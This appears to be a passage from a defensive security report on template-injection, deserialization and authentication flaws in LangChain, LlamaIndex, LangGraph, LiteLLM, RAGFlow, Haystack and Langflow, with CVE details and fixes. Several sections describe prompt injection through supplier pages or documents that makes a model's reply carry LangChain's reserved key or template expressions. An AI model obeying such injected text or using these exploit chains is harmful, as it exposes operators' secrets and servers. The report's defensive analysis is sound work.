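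Developers sometimes create the same risk without any settings page, by joining a customer's name to the template before Jinja2 reads it.

### What a template can evaluate

Python's format strings are simpler than Jinja2 templates and use single braces. `{name}` inserts a value, `{customer.name}` reads an attribute of an object, and `{order[date]}` looks up an entry in a collection. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026), format strings cannot call methods. LangChain calls them f-string templates, but a real f-string is part of a program's source code and can contain any Python expression, including function calls.

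Reading attributes can still be dangerous, because a template can follow the same links between Python objects that let model-written code get past filters. One link leads from a function to the global variables of the file that defines it. From there, a template may reach the server's environment variables, where operators often keep API keys and database passwords. The damage depends on which objects the program passes to the template, and is limited if they are simple strings.

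A Jinja2 template can also call the functions it finds. In Jinja2's ordinary environment (the object that holds the engine's settings), this lets a template run operating-system commands. Passing in only plain text does not prevent this, because even a text string has attributes that lead to such functions.

Most of these links depend on special attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores, and Jinja2's sandboxed environment blocks those attributes. According to OSV, it leaves other attributes and methods available. If the company passed the florist's template an order object with a `cancel` method, the template could cancel the order from inside the sandbox. A template could also keep the server busy with a very long loop. The sandbox is much safer when the program gives the template only text, numbers and lists.

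The right precaution depends on who supplies the template, so the table sorts the published flaws that way.

| Source of the template | Product | CVE | Affected versions | Fixed in | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Haystack | CVE-2024-41950 | Before 2.3.1 | 2.3.1 | 7.5 |
| User | LangChain (langchain-core) | CVE-2025-65106 | Up to 0.3.79; 1.0.0 to 1.0.6 | 0.3.80, 1.0.7 | 8.3 |
| User | LangChain (langchain-core) | CVE-2026-40087 | Before 0.3.84; 1.x before 1.2.28 | 0.3.84, 1.2.28 | 5.3 |
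| User | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42203 | From 1.80.5 up to the fix | 1.83.7 | 8.6 |
| User | RAGFlow | CVE-2026-28797 | Up to 0.24.0 | None listed | 8.7 |
| Unclear | RAGFlow | CVE-2026-45312 | Up to 0.24.0 | None listed | 9.9 |
| Downloaded model file | LiteLLM | CVE-2024-2952 | Before 1.34.42 | 1.34.42 | 9.8 |
| Developer | Haystack | None | 2.16.0 to 2.26.0 | 2.26.1 | None |

The scores of 8.3, 8.6 and 8.7 use version 4 of CVSS and the others use version 3, so small differences between them mean little.

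### LangChain's format strings

MITRE's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025) describes the same flaw as OSV's entry, in LangChain's ChatPromptTemplate and related classes. Before LangChain fills in a format-string template, it lists the variables the template needs. It found them with a Python function that returns the whole expression between the braces, so `{customer.name}` produced "customer.name" instead of "customer". LangChain did not check that each result was a simple name, so it accepted templates that read attributes or looked up entries, and Python evaluated those expressions when it filled in the template.

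An application is at risk only if it accepts templates from untrusted users, as the company's settings page does. Most applications use templates that the developer wrote, or none at all. The worst outcome also requires the application to pass the template more complex data than text, such as LangChain's chat message objects, through which an attacker could reach the environment variables. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the publication date as November 21, 2025 in *CVE-2025-65106* (2025). CISA had recorded no exploitation at that point.

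The repaired versions accept only simple variable names in a format string and reject anything else when the program creates the template. The repaired Semantic Kernel uses a similar allowlist. LangChain also restricted Mustache, another template format it supports. Mustache templates could previously read attributes of any object, but can now read only the contents of dictionaries, lists and tuples.

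The developers restricted Jinja2 templates the most, blocking all access to attributes and methods. This broke legitimate templates, because even printing the content of a chat message requires reading an attribute. They withdrew the restriction in version 1.1.3, saying that it had not addressed a direct vulnerability and that Jinja2 is meant only for templates from trusted sources. They still advise against accepting Jinja2 templates from untrusted users, because the engine is hard to sandbox completely. The reversal is reasonable, but an operator who had let users write Jinja2 templates while the restriction was in force would have lost that protection in a routine upgrade.

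In April 2026, OSV's *GHSA-926x-3r5x-gfhw* (2026) reported that the new check on format strings had two gaps (CVE-2026-40087). LangChain's separate classes for templates that produce a dictionary or an image address did not apply the check at all. An attacker could use these classes to copy internal data into the prompt, the model's context or a log.

The other gap involved format specifiers, which control how a value is displayed. In `{price:.2f}`, the part after the colon sets two decimal places. Python also allows a second pair of braces inside the specifier, so a program can choose the number of decimal places while it runs. LangChain had checked the name before the colon but not the braces after it. This gap was less serious than the missing checks because, in simple cases, trying to exploit it only caused an error.

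LangChain now applies the check to both classes, including when it loads a saved template, and rejects braces inside a specifier. Ordinary specifiers, such as the one for decimal places, still work.

According to OSV, the conditions for a serious leak seldom occur together. Applications that let users write templates often give them only a few simple variables, and applications that pass in complex objects usually let only developers write the templates. The same argument applies to the November flaw, so its score of 8.3 probably overstates the danger to a typical application.

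### Haystack's pipelines

A Haystack application is a pipeline of components, each passing its results to the next, and some components contain Jinja2 templates. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1447* (2026) explains that if an application let its users create and run pipelines from scratch, they could write a template that ran any code on the machine. People who only type questions into a finished pipeline can't exploit this flaw, because they supply values, not templates. OSV's *CVE-2024-41950* (2024) dates the disclosure to July 31, 2024.

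For operators who could not upgrade to version 2.3.1, Haystack's maintainers suggested keeping users away from the affected components or letting them choose only from preselected templates. The company behind the assistant could take the second approach by having its developers write a dozen greetings, some of which check the time of day, and letting each shop pick one.

### LiteLLM's test page for prompts

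The LiteLLM gateway lets users test prompt templates through an endpoint (an address that accepts requests), `/prompts/test`. This endpoint evaluated users' templates without a sandbox, according to GCVE's *GHSA-XQMJ-J6MV-4862* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' advisory of April 24. A malicious template could run any code inside the gateway's process, which may hold a database password and the operator's keys for several model providers. Depending on the installation, it could also run commands on the host machine.

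The maintainers say the endpoint required a valid LiteLLM key but made no further check on the user. A second identifier, CVE-2026-37004, appears to cover the same flaw but lists the attacker as unauthenticated. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-37004* scores it 9.8 on that basis, compared with 8.6 in MITRE's *CVE-2026-42203* (2026).

On this point the maintainers' account is more detailed and probably correct for a normally configured gateway. The person who reported the flaw may have tested a gateway that did not require keys, although neither record includes this detail. The difference matters less than a reader might infer from the scores, because a company gives a gateway key to everyone who needs to use a model. An employee with a grudge, or an outsider who found a key in a leaked program, would have had enough access.

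The records also differ on which versions are affected. Averlon's *CVE-2026-37004* lists LiteLLM 1.82.4 and earlier, while the maintainers list every release from 1.80.5 until the fix in 1.83.7. An operator who relied on Averlon's range could upgrade to a release that was still vulnerable.

Version 1.83.7 evaluates these templates in a sandbox that blocks the attributes the attack needed. As temporary measures, the maintainers also suggested blocking the endpoint at a reverse proxy (a server that receives requests before the gateway does) and replacing keys that should not have access to prompt management. Red Hat, which lists a chatbot in its Ansible Automation Platform as affected, found no workaround that met its standards. CISA had recorded no exploitation by May 8.

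An operator would have had trouble recognising the fix in LiteLLM's list of changes, *v1.83.7-stable*, which does not mention templates but includes an item called "Improve input validation on management endpoints". CodSpeed's performance test record, *fix(proxy): improve input validation on management endpoints*, identifies this item as code change d910a95. An automated summary, *Litellm Management Endpoints Jinja2 Sandbox Escape & LFR Fix*, describes the same change as a repair to the Jinja2 sandbox, so the change is probably the fix for the test endpoint.

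MITRE's *CVE-2026-47101* (2026), which the automated summary also links to that change, concerns API key permissions rather than a second repair to LiteLLM's sandbox. When an ordinary internal user created an API key, LiteLLM let them list the functions the key could reach without checking the list against the user's own permissions. A user could therefore create a key with an administrator's access. The flaw has a score of 8.8, and LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.83.14. The summary may link the two because MITRE's record lists d910a95 among its patches.

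On a gateway too old to have the fix for either flaw, an internal user whose key had lost access to prompt management could presumably have created another key with that access. Blocking the endpoint at the reverse proxy was therefore the more dependable of the two temporary measures. Anyone who upgraded to 1.83.7 because of the template flaw still needs to upgrade to 1.83.14.

### RAGFlow's workflows

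RAGFlow is an open-source RAG engine with a visual editor for connecting components into a workflow. Its Text Processing and Message components let users write templates that format a workflow's results, for instance as a letter. OSV's *CVE-2026-28797* (2026) reports that both components evaluated these templates with Jinja2 outside a sandbox, so any user with an account could run operating-system commands on the server. When the record appeared in April 2026, no patch was publicly available.

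Eight weeks later, OSV's *CVE-2026-45312* (2026) reported a similar flaw, with the same result, in the code that generates RAGFlow's prompts. Any ordinary user can create the kind of workflow that triggers it. An attacker needs an account, but anyone can create one on a server with open registration, which helps to explain the score of 9.9. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45312 (GCVE-0-2026-45312)* (2026) includes CISA's note that a proof of concept exists.

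The workflow combines a web search with a language model, and it is unclear from the published description whose text becomes the template. It could be the user's own instructions, which would put the flaw in the same group as the others here. If the text came from a search result or the model, someone without an account might be able to attack a workflow that an honest user had built. The official description mentions only an attack by a registered user.

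OSV lists no fixed version for either flaw, so an operator should look for a release later than 0.24.0 whose notes mention both. Until then, the operator would be prudent to close registration and run RAGFlow where it cannot reach other systems or their passwords.

Visual builders are more exposed to this kind of flaw than most software because they let users write templates. Langflow, another visual builder, has had a flaw in how it evaluates the templates in its flows. Removing user-written templates would make these products less useful, and a filter that searches templates for dangerous words would have the same weakness as the filters for model-written Python.

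The best fix for templates that users write is usually a simpler template language. A greeting rarely needs more than a few blanks, and the repaired LangChain format strings provide only those. Where users need loops and conditions, the operator can run Jinja2 in its sandbox and pass in only plain values. The operator can also run the engine in a separate process with no access to keys or internal services, so that a flaw in the sandbox would expose little.

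### A template inside a model file

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers showing where each turn begins. The markers differ between models, so people who publish a model for download often include a chat template, written in Jinja2, that formats conversations for it. The template is in `tokenizer_config.json`, a settings file for the tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens.

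INCIBE's *CVE-2024-2952* (2024) reports that LiteLLM passed the chat template from a settings file to Jinja2 without adequate safeguards. An attacker who wrote a malicious settings file could run code on the server when LiteLLM handled a request. The flaw affects versions before 1.34.42.

The LiteLLM flaw's score of 9.8 implies that an attacker needs no account and no help from the victim. But in practice the attacker has to get LiteLLM to read the settings file, for example by publishing an attractive model and waiting for an operator to choose it. The operator might well check the model's weights for hidden code without thinking to check the settings file.

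The fixes that suit users' greetings do not work for chat templates. The developer cannot write the template in advance because it depends on the model, and a language with only simple blanks cannot loop over the messages in a conversation. A sandbox is therefore the natural choice, and it should cause few problems because a chat template mostly needs lists and text, which have no methods that could cancel an order or delete a file. Operators can add some protection by using only models from publishers they trust and keeping a reviewed copy of the template, so that a later download cannot silently replace it.

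### When the developer wrote the template

Haystack's ChatPromptBuilder had a flaw that could affect an application even if its developer wrote every template and users supplied only the values. The component uses Jinja2 to produce a list of chat messages, which can contain images and tool-related data as well as text. Aikido (2026), a security company that found the flaw before it had a CVE, explains that the component could interpret a user's value as structured content instead of treating it as plain text.

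Jinja2 had kept the template and the value separate. The problem arose in Haystack's extension, which apparently recognised structured content by special delimiters in the finished text and could not distinguish the developer's delimiters from a user's. The apostrophe in the query for Ms O'Reilly's orders caused the same kind of problem.

This flaw might let a user pass their own text to the model labelled as a tool result, which an application may give more weight than a user's message. It does not appear to let anyone run code. Aikido rates the risk as high, at 71 points on its own scale.

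Haystack 2.26.1 converts inserted values to plain text, and its developers added tests with the delimiters that had caused the confusion. This is the right fix when the developer writes the template. A sandbox or a simpler template language would not have helped, because the template was harmless and the mistake was in how Haystack handled the value after inserting it. Developers who build chat messages directly, as LangChain recommends for many chatbots, avoid the template engine, but they still have to store a user's words as text and not as a tool result.

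### When the model writes the template

A program can also pass a model's reply to a template engine. Suppose the assistant at Miller's drafts a letter to a customer, and the program runs it through Jinja2 to fill in the order number. Jinja2 would evaluate any expression in the draft on the server, and an attacker could put one there through prompt injection, perhaps with a hidden sentence in a supplier's document. Of the flaws in the table, only the one in RAGFlow's prompt generator might work this way, but the testing tool AgentFuzz has found a program that rendered a model's output as a template.

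The developer can avoid the problem by writing a fixed letter as the template, with one blank for the order number and another for the model's paragraph. Jinja2 inserts both as values and does not evaluate any expressions in the model's text. If the model has to decide where the order number goes, the program can use ordinary string replacement to swap an agreed placeholder in the draft for the number, which also avoids evaluating the model's text.

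## Saved data that comes back as live objects: LangChain and LlamaIndex serialization

A file that an application wrote itself may contain a stranger's data, and with some formats the application will create objects or run code when it reads the file back. Developers generally know to be careful with a template from a stranger, but they have less reason to suspect a file from their own application.

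### Why agents save their state

Suppose Ms O'Reilly asks the assistant at Miller's for a refund that needs a manager's approval, and the manager is at lunch. A server restart could erase the conversation from memory, so the program saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, and continues from it when the manager replies. LangGraph, a library from LangChain's developers for building agents as a series of connected steps, has built-in support for checkpoints.

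Agents save other things too. A message history lets the assistant take the refund into account if Ms O'Reilly comes back next week. A cache keeps earlier results so that the operator doesn't pay for the same model call twice. Streaming shows the user each part of an answer as it arrives. Some of LangChain's older streaming functions converted data to the saved form and back, so an application could be reloading saved data even if it never wrote a file.

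In all these cases the program has to turn objects into text or bytes (serialization) and later rebuild them (deserialization). A chat message is harder to rebuild than a list of words because in LangChain it is an object of a particular class (a type of object with its own data and functions), so the saved copy has to record which class to use.

### Pickle, and lists of permitted classes

Python's pickle format can save almost any object with no extra work from the developer, which makes it tempting for storing an agent's mix of messages, tables and tool results. *pickle*, the format's official documentation (Kerr and Warsaw), explains that a pickle file stores the names of the classes and functions it refers to, not their code. The loader imports whatever has those names on the server, so whoever writes the file can choose code that is already there and have the loader run it before the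 application can inspect the result.

JSON, a text format that most programming languages can read, is much more limited. By default it can represent text, numbers, lists and dictionaries (sets of named values), but no custom classes. Reading untrusted JSON therefore does not in itself let anyone run code. Plain JSON also can't restore a LangChain message, so frameworks add their own convention, in which a dictionary with a special label stands for an object. The loader looks up the class and builds the object only if the class is on a list of permitted classes. A developer can restrict pickle in a similar way by replacing the function that looks up names.

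The safety of such a list depends on the classes on it, because creating an object runs its constructor, the code that sets it up, and some constructors open files or network connections.

Signing the saved data helps if an attacker alters a file in storage, but not if the application itself saves the attacker's data, because the application will then sign that data too.

### LangChain's reserved key

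That second situation arose in LangChain. A researcher at the security company Cyata (2025) reported the flaw, CVE-2025-68664, on December 4, 2025, and the maintainers acknowledged it the next day. NVD received the record on the evening of December 23, though Cyata's timeline gives the 24th, probably because of a time zone difference.

LangChain's `dumps()` and `dumpd()` functions save objects, and `load()` and `loads()` rebuild them. In the saved form, the reserved key `lc` marks a dictionary as a LangChain object. A dictionary without the key is plain data, such as a document's metadata.

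But plain data can also contain an `lc` key. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) explains that the saving functions did not escape free-form dictionaries containing `lc`, so an outsider's dictionary could look exactly like a genuine LangChain object in the saved copy. When the application loaded the copy, it treated the dictionary as genuine and built the object it described. The apostrophe in Ms O'Reilly's name caused the same confusion in the order lookup.

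The mistake is in the code that saves data, although the harm occurs when the data is loaded. That may be why the flaw survived for two and a half years in one of the most closely examined AI frameworks. Cyata's researcher started with the loading code, where an attack would take effect, and took some time to notice that the saving code was missing a step. LangChain paid a $4,000 bounty for the report. According to Cyata, the project's previous bounties had not exceeded $125.

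### How a model's reply could carry the key

LangChain represents a model's reply as a message object. Besides the text, the object has fields for structured data, including `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`. LangChain's maintainers consider these fields the most common route for an attack, because an attacker can influence them through prompt injection.

For example, a supplier's web page might contain hidden instructions that lead the model to produce a reply with the reserved key in one of those fields. The reply does nothing until the application passes it through one of the affected streaming functions, or saves and reloads it as part of the conversation. LangChain then builds an object that the supplier described. A developer who had removed every dangerous tool from the agent could still have been exposed.

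This route exploits the flaw through the model, but a user's input or a document's metadata could carry the key just as well if the application saved it in the same way.

The advisory lists 12 affected features or patterns of use, including `astream_log()`, version 1 of `astream_events()` (version 2 is not vulnerable), the message history component `RunnableWithMessageHistory`, caches in langchain-community, and several stores that reload documents. It also lists loading untrusted items from the LangChain Hub, where people share prompts. There, an attacker could write the whole saved object without waiting for an application to save it. Cyata advises operators to upgrade even if they find none of these features in their code, because much of the saving and loading happens inside the framework.

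### What an attacker could obtain

The most direct harm was leaked secrets. A saved connection to a model provider needs an API key, but the key shouldn't be stored in the saved copy. LangChain's format therefore allows a reference to a secret, and by default the loader filled in the value from the server's environment variables. An attacker who could add their own reference could make the loader copy any environment variable into the data, then read it if the application later displayed that data.

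An attacker could also make LangChain create objects with chosen parameters. According to OSV, this works only for serializable classes in the trusted packages langchain_core, langchain and langchain_community. Cyata also lists integration packages such as langchain_openai and langchain_aws. Most permitted classes have harmless constructors, but some make network calls or work with files. Even before the fix, the loader refused classes outside the trusted packages, which made it much more restrictive than pickle.

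The sources disagree about whether the flaw allows code execution. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* rates it critical and states that remote attackers can run arbitrary code. Cyata looked for a way to do this through loading alone and did not find one. The closest it found was a permitted prompt template class that could contain a Jinja2 template, which would run code only if the application later rendered it. Red Hat's statement is therefore too strong for applications in general, but an operator can't rule out code execution without knowing what the application does with the objects it loads.

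OSV scores the flaw 9.3, and NVD's analysts score it 8.2. Their CVSS ratings differ only on whether the harm can spread beyond the vulnerable component. Both scores are based on a serious loss of secrets and limited changes to data, so neither depends on code execution.

### The December fix

Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of langchain-core fix the flaw in the saving step. If a plain dictionary contains the reserved key, LangChain now wraps the dictionary to mark it as data, and the loader unwraps it without creating an object from it.

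The maintainers also made loading stricter, in case an attacker found another way to get an object into saved data:

- A new setting, `allowed_objects`, limits which classes the loader may build. By default it permits only LangChain's core classes, and developers have to add their own.
- The loader no longer reads secrets from environment variables unless a developer turns this on.
- The loader rejects Jinja2 templates by default.

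The third change partly compensates for the loss of the Jinja2 restriction that LangChain withdrew in version 1.1.3, but it applies only to templates loaded from saved data. A developer's own templates still work.

The maintainers call these breaking changes but expect most applications to keep working. Their advisory is inconsistent about one common case, saved objects from partner packages, such as a connection to OpenAI's models. It says the default list is limited to langchain_core, but also that these objects will load without changes. Developers who save such objects should test them before upgrading a live system.

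OSV's entry also omits a vulnerable range that NVD lists, from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. It gives 0.3.81 as the only fixed release, so a scanner that relied on OSV alone could treat version 1.1 as safe because its number is higher. Operators also need to check the version of langchain-core itself, since other LangChain packages install it as a dependency.

### The same mistake in JavaScript

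LangChain's JavaScript edition uses the same reserved key and had the same flaw, CVE-2025-68665. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-68665* locates it in the `toJSON()` method, which JavaScript calls automatically when a program converts an object to JSON text. A developer could therefore have used the vulnerable code without calling a LangChain function to save anything. LangGraph's JavaScript checkpoints may also be affected, according to the same entry.

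Here the list of permitted classes is a set of import maps, tables the loader uses to find each class. The developer controls their contents, so the maintainers saw no need for a separate setting like `allowed_objects`. They added warnings that developers should never fill the maps from user input.

The repaired version wraps dictionaries that contain the reserved key, as the Python version does, and no longer reads environment variables by default. It stops with an error if a secret is missing, whereas the old code continued with an empty value. It also rejects data nested more than 50 levels deep, which an attacker could otherwise use to crash the program.

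NVD's *CVE-2025-68665* lists the fixed versions as 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 of @langchain/core, and 0.3.37 and 1.2.3 of the langchain package for JavaScript. These are easy to confuse with the Python version numbers, because 0.3.80 is safe from this flaw in JavaScript but is the last vulnerable release of its series in Python. That Python release had fixed November's template flaw, so operators who upgraded to it for that fix had to upgrade again a month later.

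GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) gives the JavaScript flaw a score of 8.6. Docker Scout lists an EPSS estimate of about 0.05%, so exploitation within 30 days seemed unlikely.

### A list that was too long

In May 2026, GCVE's *GHSA-PJWX-R37V-7724* (2026) reported that some of LangChain's own older code overrode the strict default by calling `load()` with `allowed_objects` set to "all", which permits every class on LangChain's full list (CVE-2026-44843). The code was in three features already on December's list: `RunnableWithMessageHistory`, `astream_log()` and version 1 of `astream_events()`.

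The flaw let an attacker create any object that LangChain trusts, although these features needed only a few of them. Unlike pickle, it did not let the attacker create arbitrary Python objects.

An application is at risk only if it accepts structured input, such as JSON, from untrusted users and passes it to LangChain without first reducing it to a fixed, harmless form. LangChain must also keep the nested structure in its record of the run, and one of the affected features must later reload that record. An application that extracts the user's words as plain text before calling LangChain is unlikely to be exposed. The attack does not need the model, because the user supplies the structure directly.

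The most realistic damage is probably to the message history. Suppose the website at Miller's passes everything a browser sends straight to LangChain. A customer could then add an object that LangChain rebuilds as an assistant message promising a full refund. The message would stay in the history, and the model would treat it as its own earlier output each time the customer returned. An attacker could also create a system message, which normally carries the developer's instructions. GCVE lists stolen credentials and requests to other servers as other possible results, if a permitted class reads keys or contacts an address when the program creates an object from it.

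The same release closed a narrow gap in the escaping added in December. A faulty check for LangChain's own references to secrets let some of an attacker's dictionaries be saved without the protective wrapping, so loading them could again turn them into objects.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) scores the May flaw 8.2 and lists 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 as the fixed versions. CISA's May 27 assessment, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-44843*, recorded no exploitation. LangChain is deprecating all three features and recommends its newer streaming and memory functions. The maintainers also plan to make developers specify which classes `load()` may build. They advise against using `load()` on request bodies, tool inputs or chat messages at all.

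### A misleading name in LlamaIndex

GitLab's *CVE-2025-3108* (2025) reports that LlamaIndex's JsonPickleSerializer tried pickle first when loading, so an attacker who could supply the saved data could run any code. A developer might reasonably have expected it to read JSON and use pickle only when JSON would not work. It had no list of permitted classes to restrict an attacker, whereas LangChain still had one despite its flaws.

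Version 0.12.41 of llama-index-core renamed the component to PickleSerializer and added a warning to use it only on safe data. GitLab mentions no change to how the component loads data. A warning in the documentation works only if someone reads it, unlike the opt-in flag on LangChain's web tools. The new name is probably more useful than the warning, since a developer sees it while writing the code.

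The published records differ on which version the flaw begins in. GitLab's description gives versions 0.12.27 to 0.12.40, but its list of affected versions starts at 0.11.15. It is safer to act on the longer range.

GitLab scores the flaw 5.0, and OSV's *CVE-2025-3108* (2025) scores it 7.5. Both rate the attack as difficult and dependent on a user's participation, but GitLab rates the harm as limited and OSV rates it as severe. OSV's rating is more convincing, since the flaw can give an attacker complete control of the system. GitLab also files the flaw under incomplete documentation, CWE-1112, so a search for unsafe deserialization by its usual CWE number would miss it. The original description, in OpenCVE's *Unsafe Deserialization in JsonPickleSerializer Enables Remote Code Execution in run-llama/llama_index*, lists "misleading design" and a lack of validation among several causes.

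### LangGraph's checkpoints and caches

Between November 2025 and June 2026, LangGraph had four advisories for flaws in how it reloads its own saved data. The first score in the table uses CVSS version 4, and the others use version 3.

| Advisory | CVE | Saved data | What an attacker needs | CVSS score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | CVE-2025-64439 | Checkpoints in JSON | A way to get data into a checkpoint | 7.4 | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
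| March 2026 | CVE-2026-27794 | Cache entries in pickle | Write access to the cache | 6.6 | langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.0 |
| March 2026 | CVE-2026-28277 | Checkpoints in msgpack | Write access to the checkpoint store | 6.8 | langgraph 1.0.10, as an option |
| June 2026 | CVE-2026-48775 | Checkpoints in JSON | Write access to the checkpoint store | 6.8 | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 |

The first is the most serious because an outsider might be able to exploit it just by using the application. LangGraph normally saves checkpoints in msgpack, a compact binary format. According to OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5*, LangGraph switched to JSON if msgpack could not encode some of the text. Its JSON loader could rebuild custom objects, and before version 3.0.0 nothing limited which functions it called to do so. An attacker who got suitable data into a checkpoint could therefore run any Python code when the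 application resumed. As Kerr and Warsaw would expect, the danger came from the convention LangGraph had added to JSON, not from JSON itself. The fix introduced a list of permitted classes and deprecated saving in JSON.

LangGraph's cache had a similar fallback, to pickle. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2574* (2026), an application is at risk only if its developer has turned on caching, which is off by default, and an attacker can write to the cache. Version 4.0.0 turns the fallback off unless a developer asks for it. Zero Day Initiative, the bug-buying programme whose researchers found the flaw, scores it 8.1 in *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), while OSV scores it 6.6. The scores differ because OSV assumes the attacker needs high privileges, which is true of a properly protected cache server but not of one that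 anyone on the network can use without a password.

CrewAI's code tool similarly switched to a weaker sandbox when Docker was unavailable. In each case the program kept working after the safer method failed, but with less protection than its developer had reason to expect. Stopping with an error would have been safer, though less convenient.

Msgpack checkpoints had the same problem. GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) reports that an attacker who altered a stored checkpoint might be able to run code when the application loaded it. LangGraph 1.0.10 added a strict mode that rebuilds only a built-in set of safe types, such as dates and decimal numbers, and any the developer lists. When a developer compiles an agent, LangGraph can work out most of that list from the data types the agent declares.

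But strict mode is off by default. Without it, LangGraph still rebuilds unlisted types and only logs a warning. This may explain why MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* states that no patch is public, while GCVE lists 1.0.10 as the fix. Upgrading alone gives little protection. The operator also has to set `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` and check that the component storing the checkpoints supports the list, because some do not.

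In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) reported that the JSON loader could still rebuild objects an application did not expect, despite the list added in November. LangGraph's maintainers describe this flaw and the msgpack one as defence-in-depth issues. They know of no exploitation and no practical way to attack existing deployments, and point out that anyone who can alter stored checkpoints has already caused a serious incident.

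That is a fair reason for the moderate scores, but the condition is easier to meet if an application keeps its checkpoints in the database that its agent queries, because an SQL injection flaw might then give an outsider write access. For the assistant at Miller's, the simplest precaution is to store checkpoints under a separate database account that the order lookup cannot use.

### Model files

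An operator can also load dangerous saved data by downloading a model. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running and training models, had a function that resumed training from a checkpoint, which here means a saved copy of a partly trained model, not of a conversation. GitLab's *CVE-2024-3568* (2024) reports that the function, `load_repo_checkpoint()`, used pickle to read data that might come from an untrusted source. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking checkpoint that ran code on the machine of anyone who loaded it. The flaw affects every version before 4.38.0, which fixed it.

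GitLab scores the flaw 3.4, while Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-3568* (2024) lists NVD's score as 9.6. The lower score is based on the assumption that an attack would at most cause a small loss of service, which is hard to reconcile with a description of arbitrary code execution. NVD's score better reflects the harm, and it takes into account that the victim has to load the file. Neither score reflects how few people use this function, which matters only to those who train models with the library's TensorFlow classes.

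A signature would show that a downloaded checkpoint came from its publisher unchanged, but not that the publisher was honest. A format that cannot refer to functions gives better protection, and the restriction matters little for the model itself because its weights are only numbers. Hugging Face's safetensors is such a format. Someone who needs an older pickle file can load it in an isolated container without keys or network access and convert the weights to safetensors there.

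## Langflow: repeated flaws in a visual agent builder and attacks on it

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen. Its users write code and save it on the server as part of their normal work, so the main safeguard is the login, which has had repeated flaws. Attackers have exploited many of Langflow's flaws, whereas most of those in other frameworks have no recorded attacks.

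### Why the login matters so much

Suppose the company behind the assistant at Miller's had built it in Langflow. A developer drags boxes for the clerk's question, the order lookup and the model onto a canvas and connects them into what Langflow calls a flow. No ready-made box calculates the last day a customer can return a parcel, so the developer adds a custom component, a box containing a few lines of Python. Langflow runs this code on its server whenever a question passes through the flow.

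IBM owns Langflow through its purchase of the database company DataStax and now receives Langflow's vulnerability reports. IBM's *Security Bulletin* of August 5, 2026, describes custom Python components and the checking of their code as supported features.

A filter can do little here, because the returns calculation and an attacker's program are both Python code sent to the same feature, and the important difference is who sent them. A missing login check in Langflow can let a stranger run code on the server and obtain the passwords and model providers' keys that the flows use, whereas in many web applications it exposes one function or some of the data.

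Until recently, Langflow did not ask for a password by default. Its automatic login option signs in every visitor as a superuser, an administrator with full rights. The option is convenient on a developer's own laptop, and according to a comment in the code, it "should only be used in development environments". But The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) found it still on by default in version 1.12.8, released in October 2026.

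Langflow servers often end up on the public internet. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, an analysis by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity for the security company VulnCheck, points out that Langflow lets outsiders try a flow in a shared playground, which encourages people to put the server online. The analysis found hundreds of vulnerable servers still reachable. Some servers instead start as internal prototypes and are put online later, perhaps without anyone thinking to recheck the login settings.

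### The code checker that ran code

Langflow has an endpoint that checks the code developers write for custom components. Before version 1.3.0, this endpoint accepted requests without a login, and an attacker could use it to execute any code on the server. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 9.8 and recommends upgrading to 1.3.0 or restricting network access. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on May 5, 2025, four weeks after its publication.

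VulnCheck classified the flaw as missing authentication, and NVD classified it as code injection. Both are right, since a login check would have blocked unauthenticated users, and a checker that never executed the code would have been safe even without a login.

CVE-2026-33017, which CISA added to its catalog in March 2026, is another code injection flaw. According to a researcher's post quoted by Intruder, it reaches the same dangerous operation as CVE-2025-3248 through a different endpoint. The researcher advises searching the code for that operation, because fixing one endpoint leaves any other route to it open.

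AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-7873)* reports another code injection flaw in the code-validation endpoint, the same endpoint affected by CVE-2025-3248. The new flaw affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, and version 1.10.1 fixed it. Operators who had installed 1.3.0 to fix CVE-2025-3248 therefore still had a code injection flaw in that endpoint.

CVE-2026-0768 also lets an attacker without an account run any Python code. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting it by September 1, 2026.

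### A profile picture and the signing key

CVE-2026-33497 could let an attacker log in as an administrator, although it did not run code. Langflow shows profile pictures on its login screen, so the endpoint that delivers them must work before login. According to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), this endpoint added a folder name and a file name from the request to the path of the picture folder, without checking that the result was inside that folder. This flaw, called path traversal, let an outsider read any file that Langflow could open.

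One of those files contained the key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. After a user logs in, the server gives the browser a signed token, which the browser sends with each later request in place of the password. The server accepts any token with a valid signature, so anyone with the key can make a token for any account, including an administrator's, without knowing a password.

The flaw affects every version before 1.7.1. GitHub scores it 8.7 under CVSS 4, and NVD scores it 7.5 under CVSS 3.1. NVD's score probably reflects only the loss of confidentiality, which understates the danger when the exposed file is the signing key.

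Langflow 1.7.1 rejected requests for a parent folder and checked that the resulting path began with the text of the permitted path. LangChain's web crawler used a similar text comparison, which links to other sites could bypass. CrowdSec reports no such bypass in Langflow, but version 1.9.0, released on April 14, 2026, now compares the paths as folders and files instead of as text.

### Ways around the restrictions

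An operator can turn off custom components, so that users can combine only the supplied ones. This is useful where many employees need to edit flows but only a few should be able to run code. IBM's bulletin of August 5 reported that logged-in users could bypass this restriction, and IBM's *Security Bulletin* of August 24, 2026 described two more ways to do so.

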